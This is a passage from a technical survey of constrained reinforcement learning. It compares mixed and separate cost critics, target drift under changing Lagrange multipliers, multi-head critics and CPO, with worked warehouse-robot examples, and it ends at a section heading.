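where the sums run over actions. So if the algorithm uses full observed returns and weights the observed costs with the current multipliers, a mixed critic that is 2.6 too low adds noise to the update but doesn't change its average direction.

The result changes when the algorithm bootstraps, meaning that it replaces the later part of the return with a prediction. If a mixed critic has not yet adjusted to a new multiplier, the algorithm in effect applies the new multiplier to the immediate cost and the old one to all later costs. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a smooth route or a rough one with the same immediate cost, but the expected future wear is 5 after a step on the smooth route and 9 after a step on the rough one. The wear multiplier has just risen from 0.5 to 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct extra penalty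 for the rough route is 2 × 0.99 × 4 = 7.9, but the unadjusted critic gives 0.5 × 0.99 × 4 = 2.0. If the rough route brings 5 more units of reward, the policy should avoid it, but the one-step TD estimate is 3 higher for the rough route.

GAE lies between these two cases. Let e(s) be the amount by which the critic's weighted cost is too low in state s. Substituting this error into the GAE sum and collecting terms shows that it changes the estimated cost advantage by

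e(s(t)) − γ(1 − κ) [ e(s(t+1)) + γκ e(s(t+2)) + (γκ)² e(s(t+3)) + … ]

The first term is a baseline error and is harmless on average. The rest depends on where the action leads, so it can bias the update, except at κ = 1, where it disappears. At κ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, an error that affects only the next state has a weight of about 5%. The total weight is 38% for an error that lasts ten steps and 83% for one that lasts indefinitely. GAE therefore protects well against outdated predictions of costs that arrive within a few steps, but much less against errors that differ between actions for a long time.

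Under this formula, a large error can also be harmless. If e is the same in every state, it shifts the advantage of every action equally, and the shift averages out of the policy update. The update's average direction can change only if the error differs between the states that different actions lead to. The gap of 7.5 in the first example is therefore not enough to judge the damage without knowing how V_2 varies from state to state. The slow TD correction is also less worrying, because the uniform part of the error, which TD learning corrects most slowly, matters least.

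Some algorithms have no such protection because their policy update relies on an action-value critic. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two common methods for continuous actions, adjust the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns a higher value. Suppose accelerating by a adds 10a to the robot's future reward and 4a² to its future wear. The acceleration that maximises 10a − 4λ_2 a² is 10 / (8λ_2), or 2.5 at λ_2 = 0.5 and about 0.6 at λ_2 = 2. If λ_2 rises from 0.5 to 2 but a mixed critic still reflects the old value, the update moves the policy towards an acceleration four times too large. The update doesn't use observed costs, which could correct this error.

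Critic errors seem to hurt such methods even without target drift. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests tasks with continuous actions and rewards that can be positive or negative, as happens when costs enter the reward. Resetting the networks from time to time reduced errors in the value estimates, but policy updates that do not maximise the action value did consistently better than existing methods with resets.

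### Why practitioners separated the critics earlier

Designers were avoiding drifting targets well before anyone had proved the bias. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained video game characters, for which a developer would rather state how often a character may do something than search for penalty weights. In the smaller of their two environments, an agent must reach a goal under up to five constraints. For example, it may stand in lava on at most 1% of steps and must look at a marker on at least 90%.

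Their algorithm is a version of SAC with K + 1 separate critics, one for the reward and one for each constraint. They explain that separating the critics keeps changes in the multipliers from rapidly changing the scale of the objective each critic learns, so each critic only has to track the agent's changing behaviour. Stooke and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2020 for separating the reward critic from a single cost critic. The argument is especially strong for SAC because it updates the policy directly from the critics, so when a multiplier changes, the next policy update uses the new weighted sum.

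The multipliers in that environment can change quickly because their learning rate is 0.03, compared with 0.0003 for the critics, although the algorithm updates the critics ten times for each multiplier update. Roy and colleagues give a sensible reason for the design and an example of it working, but they did not run a mixed critic for comparison, so their results don't show how much the design helps.

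Separating the critics can also introduce a mistake that a mixed critic avoids. SAC trains two copies of each critic and uses the smaller estimate, because an actor that maximises a single estimate tends to exploit its overestimates. The published algorithm takes the smaller estimate for costs too. A low estimate is cautious for a reward but optimistic for a cost, so the larger of the two estimates would seem safer for costs. A mixed critic trained on reward minus weighted costs does not have this problem, because the smaller of two combined values is cautious about both parts. (It also means that the linear relation between the designs no longer holds exactly, since the smaller of two sums is generally not the sum of the smaller parts.)

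### Successor features

Separate critics repeat some work, because the one that predicts future collisions and the one that predicts future wear both have to learn where the robot is likely to go. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* proposes an algorithm called SafeDSR that learns this only once.

The paper describes a mixed baseline, SafeDQN, which trains one action-value network on r − λc. According to the paper, the whole network must adapt when the multiplier changes a lot, and this is slow. The paper also considers separate predictors for reward and cost that use the multiplier only when the agent chooses an action. This removes the drift caused by the changing multiplier, but both predictors must learn the environment's dynamics, which the paper says takes a lot of computation and is unnecessary.

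SafeDSR instead describes each state and action by a vector of learned features φ(s, a). It then learns the successor features M(s, a), the expected discounted sum of those features along the agent's future path. If the reward and cost on each step are weighted sums of the features, with weights w_r and w_c, then

Q_R(s, a) = M(s, a) · w_r and Q_C(s, a) = M(s, a) · w_c

The agent picks the action with the largest Q_R − λQ_C. The training target for M does not include the reward, the cost or the multiplier λ.

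As a simplified example, let the features mark whether the robot is at a delivery point, in a side corridor or in the main aisle, and suppose that some action leads to discounted visits of M = (2, 3, 10). If a delivery earns 5 and each step in the corridor costs 1, the action's reward value is 10 and its cost value is 3. The combined value is 4 at λ = 2 and 1 at λ = 3, with no further training. Separate critics adjust to the new λ equally fast. But if people move from the corridor to the aisle, so that each step in the aisle costs 1 and the corridor is free, the cost value becomes 10 as soon as the algorithm learns the new weights w_c, while a separate cost critic would have to relearn all its predictions.

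That second ability is SafeDSR's main purpose. In the paper's tests, the agent adapted to a changed layout of costs within a few interactions and performed about as well as established algorithms when the layout stayed fixed. The tests used a two-dimensional maze with four movements and only one cost, so they show little about problems with many constraints.

The method also has moving targets. M is learned for a particular policy, so it becomes outdated when a new multiplier changes which actions the agent prefers. The algorithm also learns the features φ while it learns M, so changes in φ move the target for M. The researchers reduce this second problem by using a slowly updated copy of the feature network and by freezing the features after a set number of steps. The linear form adds a further restriction. If a cost cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of the features, its estimates will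 be wrong for every action, however accurate M is.

### Slow multipliers as a defence of the mixed critic

If the multipliers change slowly enough, so that v in the lag formula is small, a mixed critic stays close to its target and the bias hardly matters.

The convergence proof for Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), by Tessler and colleagues, makes this precise for one constraint. It requires the critic to learn fastest and the multiplier slowest, as described earlier, and the ratio of each step size to the next larger one to shrink to zero. The policy and multiplier are then nearly constant on the critic's timescale, so TD learning brings the critic to the correct value for the current policy and multiplier. On the policy's timescale, the critic has already converged and the multiplier is nearly constant. On the multiplier's timescale, the policy has already adjusted to the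 current multiplier.

For example, suppose the step sizes at update k are 1/k^0.6 for the critic, 1/k^0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier. If the second cost exceeds its limit by 3 and V_2 = 5, each update changes the multiplier by 3/k, which moves the mixed target by 15/k. A critic that closes a fraction 1/k^0.6 of the gap at each update lags the target by roughly 15/k^0.4. The lag is 2.4 after 100 updates, 0.4 after 10,000 and 0.06 after a million. It disappears in the limit, so a proof that a mixed critic converges can be compatible with a proof that moving multipliers bias it.

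The lag also shrinks as the algorithm converges. At convergence, each cost is either at its limit or below it with a multiplier of 0, so the multipliers stop changing and the critic can catch up. Target drift is therefore mainly a problem early in training, after a disturbance, or when the multipliers oscillate. If the critic closes 10% of the gap to its target per update, a multiplier that completes a cycle every 100 updates leaves an error about half as large as the swing in the target. If a cycle takes 1,000 updates, the error is about 6% of the swing. Fast oscillation may sustain itself, because the multiplier keeps rising until the policy's delayed response takes effect.

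*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* extends the case for mixed critics to several constraints. In its constrained algorithm, the policy updates fastest, the critic more slowly and the multipliers slowest of all. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². This matches the best known rate for comparable unconstrained methods, so a mixed critic need not worsen the rate at which the error falls. But the result assumes bounded multipliers, a long-run average reward and a critic that is linear in fixed features. It also provides little information about how large the lag is at a particular point in training.

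RCPO's experiments suggest that a mixed critic with slow multipliers can also work with neural networks. Six simulated robots had to keep their average torque below 25% of the maximum. The table shows the results with an adaptive multiplier and with the torque weight fixed at 0.1.

| Robot | Torque, adaptive multiplier | Torque, fixed weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 32.8% |
| Walker | 25.2% | 13.6% |
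| Hopper | 26.0% | 15.7% |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 28.5% |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 13.9% |
| Ant | 15.2% | 16.6% |

The adaptive runs met the limit on three robots and missed it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others. The multiplier's learning rate was 300 times smaller than the critic's in these runs, and 20 times smaller in a separate grid-world task where a rover had to avoid rocks. None of these tests included separate critics, so they show that a mixed critic can come close to the limit, but not that it does so as well or as quickly as separate critics would.

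The theorem's proof requires the critic to learn faster than the policy, but in both sets of experiments the critic's learning rate was half the policy's. However, learning rates of different networks are only roughly comparable, and the later analysis allows the policy to update faster than its critic. In both proofs, the multipliers update most slowly.

Comparing a multiplier's learning rate with a critic's can also mislead. Huang and colleagues use 0.0005 for the multipliers and 0.00003 for the critics, which makes the multipliers look about 17 times faster. But a multiplier's step is its learning rate times the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, while a critic's step depends on the gradients of a neural network. A better check for a mixed critic is to log Σ Δλ_k J_k, the average movement of its target per critic update, and divide it by the fraction of the gap to the target that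 the critic closes in each update. The algorithm already measures each J_k to update the multipliers, so the sum takes almost no extra computation.

Slow multipliers prolong violations, because the agent keeps breaking its limits while they rise. Suppose the warehouse robot exceeds its collision limit by 1 and needs λ_1 = 4 before it slows down. Starting from 0, the multiplier takes 40 updates to get there with a step size of 0.1, and 4,000 with a step size of 0.001. The extra updates take only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot they mean more collisions. Separate critics remove one of the two reasons for keeping the multipliers slow. The other remains, because a multiplier that changes before the policy can respond will overshoot.

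A designer could also stop the drift by fixing the weights in advance. Roy and colleagues tried this in their navigation task, with seven values for each penalty. Two of the 49 combinations for two constraints gave a policy that met every constraint and performed well, but none of the 343 combinations for three constraints did. Adaptive multipliers are hard to avoid when there are several constraints, so most designers of a mixed critic will have to manage some drift.

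### The policy changes too

Separate critics still have moving targets, because a change in a multiplier is meant to change the policy. If a multiplier goes from λ to λ′ and the policy's response moves the true value of the cost from V to V′, the correct weighted cost changes by

λ′V′ − λV = (λ′ − λ)V + λ′(V′ − V)

Separate critics avoid the target drift that changing the penalty weights causes in a combined critic. Both designs still have to learn the effects of the resulting change in behaviour from new data.

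The two parts of the error often have opposite signs. In the earlier example, λ_2 rises from 0.5 to 2. If the agent responds by cutting V_2 from 5 to 3, the correct weighted cost becomes 0.5 × 40 + 2 × 3 = 26. If neither kind of critic has been updated since the change, the mixed critic outputs 22.5, which is 3.5 too low, and the separate critics combine to 30, which is 4 too high. The mixed critic is slightly closer because the two parts of its error partly cancel. The direction of the error still favours separate critics here, since they overstate the penalty just after a violation while the mixed critic understates it. When a multiplier falls because its constraint has slack, the directions reverse.

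Policy changes can also destabilise separate critics. Roy and colleagues trained an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and then for 2.5 million under a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the impossible constraint grew without limit, the critics' training error diverged and performance collapsed. Target drift as defined above cannot explain this, because the critics' targets did not include the multipliers. The researchers attribute it to very large policy updates. When they normalised the multipliers to keep them bounded, the critics' error also stayed bounded.

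Training with biased critics can still produce a good final result if the policy changes slowly enough, whether the critics are mixed or separate. Wang, Liu and Lin (2023), in *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence*, study an algorithm with a separate action-value critic for the objective and each constraint. It updates the critics only once or a few times for each policy update and reuses data from older policies. Both choices reduce interaction with the environment, but they make the critics lag behind the current policy, which biases the estimated policy gradients. Wang and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions and from a starting policy that meets the constraints, the algorithm still converges to a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization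 for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) builds on this work and bounds the error of each critic after a finite time, with extra terms for offline data and for reusing older policies.

A more ambitious approach gives the critic a description of the policy as an extra input, so it can predict the effect of a policy change before seeing new data. *Functional Critics Are Essential for Actor-Critic* (2025) proposes this for the general problem of moving targets and gives an algorithm with a convergence guarantee for linear functional critics. According to the paper, earlier attempts struggled to compete with standard methods.

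A mixed critic could likewise take the multipliers λ_1, …, λ_K as inputs and learn how its prediction should change with them, but it would need experience across many combinations of multipliers. For a fixed policy, the linearity relation already specifies this change. Separate critics are in this sense a mixed critic that takes the multipliers as inputs and has the correct linear formula built in.

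## Choosing between one shared network and several networks

A designer who keeps the costs separate can use independent critics, each with its own network, or one multi-head critic that shares a network across costs. Both avoid target drift, but they differ in how much computation they need and in how learning about one cost affects the others.

### How the two designs work

*Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small multi-head critic for a two-legged walking robot. It predicts six parts of the reward, such as forward movement, torque and posture, but a critic for six costs would have the same structure. The network receives 69 numbers that describe the robot's recent states and 10 that describe its action. In the shared trunk, one layer turns the state into 128 features, another turns the action into 128 more, and a third combines them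 into 256 new features. Each of the six heads then computes its own weighted sum of these 256 features, plus a constant.

With costs in place of rewards, a training step starts from a batch of recorded steps, each of which includes all K costs. For each cost the algorithm computes a TD target, y_k = c_k + γ Q_k(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. It then adds up the squared errors of all the heads,

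L = Σ (y_k − Q_k(s, a))²

and adjusts the weights to reduce L. Each head responds only to its own error, but the trunk responds to all K errors at once. Independent critics use the same kind of target, but each error trains only its own network.

Every head must use the same next action a′. The earlier Hybrid Reward Architecture let each head use whichever next action was best for its own signal. A collision head trained that way would predict the collisions of a robot that always takes the safest action, so it would underestimate the collisions of a robot that also has to deliver parcels. The heads would also evaluate different policies, so the linearity relation would no longer apply to their weighted sum.

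If the trunk has P parameters and produces H features, a critic with K heads has P + K(H + 1) parameters, and K independent critics have K(P + H + 1) in total. The walking robot's critic has a trunk with 76,160 parameters and six heads with 257 each, for a total of about 78,000. Six full networks would have about 459,000.

Many heads can still make a small network much larger. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), 100 heads on a trunk with 64 features increased the combined size of the policy and critic by 54%, while ten heads on a similar trunk increased it by only 5%.

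### Ten constraints on a walking robot

Kim and colleagues compared three ways to build cost critics for ten constraints on a legged robot: their multi-head critic, ten independent networks each the same size as the multi-head critic, and ten smaller networks with the same total number of parameters as the multi-head critic.

| Design | Parameters | Computation time | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
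| Multi-head | 0.1 million | 0.23 s | 0.468 ± 0.120 |
| Ten full networks | 1 million | 0.56 s | 0.435 ± 0.139 |
| Ten reduced networks | 0.1 million | 0.33 s | 0.534 ± 0.205 |

The full networks took more than twice as long as the multi-head critic. The percentages reported with the timings imply that other work, such as simulation, took about 2.25 seconds in every case, so switching from one shared network to ten full ones lengthened total training time by only about 13%. This percentage increase would be larger with more constraints or a faster simulator.

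The full networks had the lowest average loss, but their advantage over the multi-head critic was only 0.033, about a quarter of either spread. The reduced networks did worst and varied most, probably because each had only a tenth of the parameters. This made their layers about a third as wide, since the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width. The multi-head critic's advantage over them was 0.066, which is also within the spreads. Kim and colleagues don't say whether the spreads are across runs or over the course of training, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

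Policies trained with the multi-head critic and with the full networks reached similar final rewards. Kim and colleagues conclude that the costs can share a trunk and that the shared network has enough capacity for all ten. Their policy update may also have hidden some critic errors, because its barrier functions hardly respond to a cost well inside its limit. Final reward is also an incomplete test of cost critics, and the comparison doesn't report the ten costs for each design. It gives only one prediction loss for all ten costs, so a poor critic for one constraint could go unnoticed.

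All three designs in the experiment estimate every cost separately, so the results help a designer choose how to separate the estimates, but not whether to separate them. They do weaken the computational argument for combining the costs, because a combined critic with the same trunk would eliminate only nine small heads.

### How costs interfere in the shared layers

A multi-head critic can learn a cost poorly when that cost's values are small. The gradient each head sends into the trunk is proportional to its prediction error times its output weights. In the earlier voltage example, a small violation added 100 times as much to the violation-count cost as to the violation-size cost. If the two value estimates differ by the same factor and both are 10% too low, the error for the count is 100 times larger. The count's head also needs output weights about 100 times larger to produce larger values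 from the same features. Its gradient into the trunk is therefore about 10,000 times larger, so the trunk learns features that help predict the count.

Adam, the usual optimiser for these networks, doesn't solve this. It divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, which largely cancels differences in scale between independent networks. But in a shared trunk, the gradients from all the heads are added together before Adam rescales them, so the small cost's share of the total doesn't change.

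*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that may show interference between two signals. Simulated robots had to move forward without falling while using little control effort. One baseline used separate networks for safety and control effort, and another used networks with a shared trunk and two heads. Both took the lower of two estimates for each signal. In 1,000 test episodes, a two-legged walker fell 88 times on average with the shared trunk and 19 times with separate networks, a large gap compared with the variation over ten seeds. However, a one-legged hopper (19 and 16 falls) and a four-legged robot (21 and 22) fell about as often with either design, and a humanoid fell in nearly every episode with both. The researchers did not test whether interference caused the walker's extra falls.

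Rare costs cause a different problem, which is that the critic has few examples to learn from. Suppose the warehouse robot touches a person on one step in 10,000. A batch of 20,000 steps then contains about two contacts. At γ = 0.99, each contact noticeably raises the correct prediction for roughly the previous 100 steps, so the correct prediction is almost zero for about 99% of the batch. An independent network has the same few examples. A shared trunk can help if it has already learned useful features from the other costs, such as the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles. But if only the rare cost depends on recognising people, the trunk gets little training signal for recognising them.

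Differences in scale are easier to fix. In the walking-robot study, Huang and colleagues rescale each part of the reward to lie between 0 and 1, using its minimum and maximum possible values. For a cost, it is simpler to divide by a typical size s_k without shifting it, then multiply the head's output by s_k before comparing it with a limit or applying a multiplier. Weighting each squared error by 1/s_k² also balances the heads' influence on the trunk. In the voltage example, the squared error for the size of violations gets a weight of 10,000, and the one for their number gets a weight of 1.

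The right scale can change as the policy improves. The PopArt method tracks the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each head's targets and trains the head to predict a normalised value, with V_k = σ_k × output + μ_k. Suppose μ_k = 2, σ_k = 1 and the output is 0.5, so the prediction is 2.5. If the statistics change to μ_k = 4 and σ_k = 2, PopArt adjusts the head's weights so that its output becomes −0.75 and the prediction stays at 2.5.

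Normalisation needs care with rare costs because, if nearly all targets are zero, σ_k is tiny and dividing by it magnifies noise. Liu and colleagues had a related problem with 200 heads, each receiving only about 1/200 of the data. They set a minimum for σ_k, updated a head's statistics only when it had at least eight samples, and left normalisation off for the first 50 updates. Without that delay, the first update produced gradient spikes of around 10,000. A large weight on a rare cost may also only make the trunk fit a few accidents, since rescaling doesn't add examples.

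### When separate heads make no difference

The earlier result for linear critics trained by TD updates has a counterpart for least squares: on fixed features, separate linear heads predict a weighted sum exactly as well as one combined head. Let the rows of a matrix Φ hold the features of the recorded states, and let y_k be the list of targets for cost k. If the columns of Φ are linearly independent, the least-squares weights for head k are

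w_k = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ y_k

Because this formula is linear in y_k, the weighted sum of the heads is

Σ λ_k w_k = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ (Σ λ_k y_k)

The right-hand side is the result of fitting one head to the weighted sum of the targets, so the two designs give the same prediction in every state.

Suppose a single feature equals 1 in one state and 2 in another. The collision targets are 3 and 1, and the wear targets are 2 and 4. Least squares gives weights of 1 for collisions and 2 for wear. With λ_1 = 4 and λ_2 = 0.5, the two heads combine to a weight of 4 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The mixed targets are 13 and 6, and fitting one head to them also gives a weight of (1 × 13 + 2 × 6) / 5 = 5. Neither design fits the mixed targets well with a single feature, but both make the same errors.

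The same calculation shows that rescaling one head's loss has no effect when the features are fixed, because each head's best fit stays the same. Interference between heads, and any remedy for it, therefore acts only through the learned trunk. Any advantage of separate heads must come from learned features or changing targets.

These two sources can act together. Suppose a robot's expected collision cost is 1 and its expected wear cost is 0 in one spot, and the values are swapped in another. With equal multipliers, a mixed critic should give the same output in both spots, so training does not require its trunk to distinguish them. If the collision multiplier then rises, the trunk has to learn the distinction, which a multi-head critic already had to learn. However, the multi-head critic's trunk also uses capacity on costs whose multipliers are zero, which a mixed critic can leave out.

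The walking-robot study by Huang and colleagues compares DDPG with one critic for the summed reward to a version with one head per part of the reward, all equally weighted. With separate heads, the total reward started to rise after about 4,000 training episodes, compared with 6,000 for the single critic. On three standard locomotion tasks, the multi-head version earned 2%, 32% and 3% more on average over ten runs. The 32% gain is uncertain because the standard deviations on that task were about half the single critic's average. Since the weights didn't change during training, target drift can't explain any of these gains. They are modest evidence that predicting each part of the reward separately helps a network learn better features, though the tasks had no cost limits.

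### Separate critics for tasks and environments

Researchers have also used separate critics when one policy has to handle several tasks. In *Multi-Critic Actor Learning*, Mysore, Cheng and colleagues (2022) trained a single policy to act in several styles, with a separate critic for each. A shared critic has to learn to tell the styles apart, and its estimates for one can interfere with those for another. With separate critics, performance improved by up to 56%, and the policy learned some styles that it failed to learn with a single critic. The researchers also used the method to move smoothly between fighting styles in an experimental version of a martial arts video game.

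Liu and colleagues study one policy trained in many variants of the same environment. If the critic's input doesn't identify the variant, the critic learns an average of the variants' values. In one example, two actions lead to rewards of 1 and 0.9 in an easy variant, and of 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. As the policy improves, the critic's prediction for both variants approaches 0.6. The worse action in the easy variant then seems to be 0.3 better than expected, while the better action in the hard variant seems to be 0.4 worse.

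Like other baseline errors, these don't change the average policy update. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that the policy reaches the same optimum with either kind of critic if the critics are exact. When each variant has its own value, every sampled update eventually makes the best action more likely, but with a shared value, some updates keep making it less likely if the best action earns different rewards in different variants. This qualifies the earlier argument that an outdated mixed critic is harmless as a baseline, because such a critic may slow learning considerably even if it leaves the average update unchanged.

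The experiments support the theory. In a simulated walking task with 100 training terrains, the average score on new terrains was 90.7 with a shared critic, 155.6 when the critic rescaled and shifted its shared features for each terrain, and 190.4 with one head per terrain. A shared critic with about five times as many parameters still levelled off, so the gain did not come from size alone. Across 16 video games, one head per level improved scores on new levels by 40.8% on average. Adding PopArt normalisation reduced this gain to 33.3%, although normalisation may help more when the signals differ greatly in scale.

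Completely separate networks for the 100 terrains learned much more slowly than the two designs with a shared trunk. This result doesn't apply directly to cost critics, because each terrain's network received only 1% of the data. In a constrained problem, every step provides a value for every cost, so independent critics can all train on the full dataset.

The larger difference is that the shared critic doesn't receive the terrain as an input, so it averages over terrains that the policy update should distinguish. A combined cost critic doesn't have this problem when the multipliers are fixed, because its target is the weighted sum of costs, which is exactly what the update needs. The closest parallel is a change in multipliers, which gives the same state different targets at different times. Both studies show that training one prediction on several targets can hurt, but neither measures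 the effect of combining costs.

### The price of separation

Training critics can add a lot of computing time. *SB-TRPO* reports update times on a navigation task for a version with a reward critic and a cost critic, and for a version with no critics, which estimates advantages from observed returns. Updates took 8.12 per epoch with the critics and 0.26 without them, a 31-fold difference. If the two critics take equal time, each further independent critic would add about 3.9 per epoch. The training schedule can affect update time even more. Other methods in the comparison took between 3.3 and 6.6 with 10 rounds of critic training per epoch, and between 54 and 88 with 40 rounds and smaller batches.

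After a small adjustment to the setting that balances safety against reward, the versions with and without critics achieved broadly similar trade-offs. A designer with a fast simulator may therefore not need critics. A Lagrangian algorithm without them can weight the observed costs by the current multipliers, which avoids target drift and interference. However, its advantage estimates are noisier, and the experiments used 20,000 steps for each policy update.

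Separate estimates can also lead an algorithm to misjudge uncertainty if, like SAC, it trains several copies of each critic and uses a low estimate. Li and colleagues point out that errors in the reward and safety estimates are often related. Suppose higher numbers are better, and one copy predicts 10 for safety and 3 for reward while another predicts 6 for safety and 8 for reward. Taking each minimum separately gives 6 and 3, a total of 9, although the copies predict totals of 13 and 14. Such a low total is overly cautious and can slow learning. Choosing the copy with the lower total is not cautious enough about safety, because it selects the higher safety estimate of 10.

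Their method, COP-Q, keeps a cautious safety estimate and adjusts the reward estimate for the correlation ρ between the two. When safety and reward have equal weight, the amount it subtracts from the average reward estimate is proportional to

σ_R (ρ + √(1 − ρ²))

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward estimates. At ρ = −0.41, the average correlation for the humanoid, the subtraction is half as large as it would be with no correlation. The table shows the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes.

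| Method | Hopper | Walker | Four-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, separate minimums | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Two-headed networks, lower total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |
| Correlation ρ | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.41 |

As the theory predicts, the benefit was by far the largest for the humanoid, which had the strongest negative correlation. COP-Q uses a shared trunk but keeps two heads, because a single combined output wouldn't show how the errors in reward and safety are related. Merging the estimates would therefore not solve the problem, which is that they are treated as unrelated.

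The method is harder to use with many costs because estimating the correlations among N signals requires at least N + 1 copies of the critic. Ten costs and a reward would need 12 copies. The method also works poorly with rare events. When Li and colleagues changed the safety signal to record only whether the robot was upright, the copies made nearly identical safety predictions, which made the correlation hard to estimate. COP-Q then had no safety advantage over separate networks, and its training was unstable on the hopper and the humanoid.

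## Turning the cost estimates into a policy update

Accurate cost estimates help only if the policy update can use them to identify which actions to change. This requires credit assignment, which here means finding which action raised which cost, and when. How much separate estimates help depends on the update rule.

### Which action raised which cost

Suppose a person approaches while the warehouse robot is at a crossing, and the robot can get out of the way by accelerating hard. Compared with its average action in that state, accelerating lowers the expected collision cost by 3 and raises the expected battery wear by 3, so the advantages are A_1 = −3 and A_2 = 3. With a pooled cost, the advantage is −3 + 3 = 0. Multiplying this by the single multiplier still gives 0, so the update is the same as if accelerating had no effect on either cost.

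Separate advantages keep an action's effects on collisions and wear distinct, and the multipliers set how much each effect counts in the update. If the robot has been colliding too often, the multipliers might be λ_1 = 4 and λ_2 = 0.5. The weighted cost advantage is then 4 × (−3) + 0.5 × 3 = −10.5, which makes hard acceleration more likely. If wear is the problem and the multipliers are 0.5 and 4, the result is +10.5, which makes hard acceleration less likely.

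A mixed critic would also resolve this case if its predictions were accurate and its weights current. It would output −10.5 under the first set of multipliers and +10.5 under the second. Pooling makes the effects cancel because it gives both costs the same weight, not because it uses only one critic.

Separate estimates also show when each cost changed. Accelerating causes wear immediately, so the wear critic has a positive TD error on that step. The expected collisions may fall only two steps later, when the robot has left the crossing, and the collision critic then has a negative TD error. GAE carries both errors back to the decision to accelerate. A mixed critic's TD errors show when the weighted total changed but not which cost changed it. Knowing which cost changed helps an engineer understand a failure, but it doesn't affect an update that uses only the total.

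### When separation adds nothing

The plain Lagrangian update is exactly such an update. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to

∇J_R − Σ λ_k ∇J_k

where each gradient ∇ shows how a small change in the policy's parameters would change a return. By the linearity relation, exact separate critics therefore give the actor (the policy network) no information that an exact mixed critic lacks.

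Most of the more elaborate rules also end up with a weighted sum of gradients, but they get the weights differently. A plain Lagrangian method has its weights before the policy update starts, so a designer can train a critic with those weights built into its target. The other rules compute the weights during the update from the current value and gradient of each cost. A mixed critic can't supply these because its target already combines the costs. These rules need a separate estimate for each cost, but the estimates can come from observed returns instead of separate critics.

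### A different time horizon for each cost

Separate estimates also let the designer choose a discount factor γ_k and a GAE parameter κ_k for each cost. This helps when one harm is immediate and another is slow. Suppose a collision usually follows a driving mistake within five steps, while running the motor hot damages the battery about 300 steps later. If both costs use γ = 0.99, the battery damage counts for 5% of its size when the robot chooses its action. Raising γ to 0.999 for the battery cost increases this to 74%.

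The same high discount factor would make the collision estimates needlessly noisy. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, the noise in an observed discounted total is proportional to 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999. Using γ = 0.9 therefore removes most of the noise, and a collision five steps ahead still counts for 59% of its undiscounted value.

Changing γ_k also changes the constraint. A limit of 2% contact per step corresponds to d_1 = 2 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.2 at γ = 0.9, and the multiplier has to grow to compensate for the smaller advantages. The designer could keep the original limit, measure J_1 with the original discount factor and use the shorter horizon only for advantages, but the update would then leave out some of the later collisions that count toward the limit. Using different discount factors also affects the proof that constrained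 problems have no duality gap. That proof relies on describing a policy by one set of discounted visit shares, but costs with different discount factors need different shares, so it no longer applies as it stands.

Adjusting κ_k is safer because it leaves the constraint unchanged and affects only how much the estimate relies on the critic. At γ = 0.99, GAE spreads its weight over roughly 5 steps when κ = 0.8, 17 when κ = 0.95 and 100 when κ = 1. Wear occurs on every step, so its critic probably becomes accurate quickly, which allows a low κ. A rare collision cost may need a κ closer to 1 until its critic has been trained on enough examples. Kim and colleagues compute a GAE advantage for each cost on their walking robots but use one discount factor throughout.

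### Linearised limits in Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, has no running multipliers. At each update it looks for the best new policy close to the current one. In the form that Kim and colleagues give, it maximises the average reward advantage of the new policy subject to

J_k + E[A_k] / (1 − γ) ≤ d_k for every k

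and to a cap on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities move. The region inside the cap is the trust region. The left-hand side of the inequality predicts the new policy's cost. It starts from the present cost J_k and adds the average cost advantage of the actions that the new policy would choose, scaled up to a discounted total.

Suppose the robot has a collision cost of J_1 = 1.9 against a limit of 2, and a wear cost of J_2 = 7 against a limit of 10. At γ = 0.99, the new policy's average collision advantage can be at most 0.1 / 100 = 0.001, and its average wear advantage at most 3 / 100 = 0.03. A candidate policy with averages of 0.002 for collisions and −0.02 for wear fails because its predicted collision cost is 2.1. It would pass under a pooled limit of 12, since the predicted total cost falls from 8.9 to 7.1.

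A single weighted cost is not enough for CPO, even with sensible weights. CPO approximates each cost limit as a linear constraint on the policy parameters, and the new policy must satisfy all of these constraints. It finds the update by solving a dual problem with one multiplier per constraint. Because the multipliers are computed during the update, they aren't available beforehand as weights for training a combined critic.

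In small problems where the algorithm can store every state in a table, each update is guaranteed to improve the reward and stay within the limits. The practical difficulty is computation. Kim and colleagues found that the time for CPO's optimisation step grew linearly with the number of constraints, because each constraint adds a dual variable and another run of an iterative solver. Exact formulas avoid much of this work when there are one or two constraints, but the robots in Kim and colleagues' study had eleven constraints.

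### Barriers and adaptive limits

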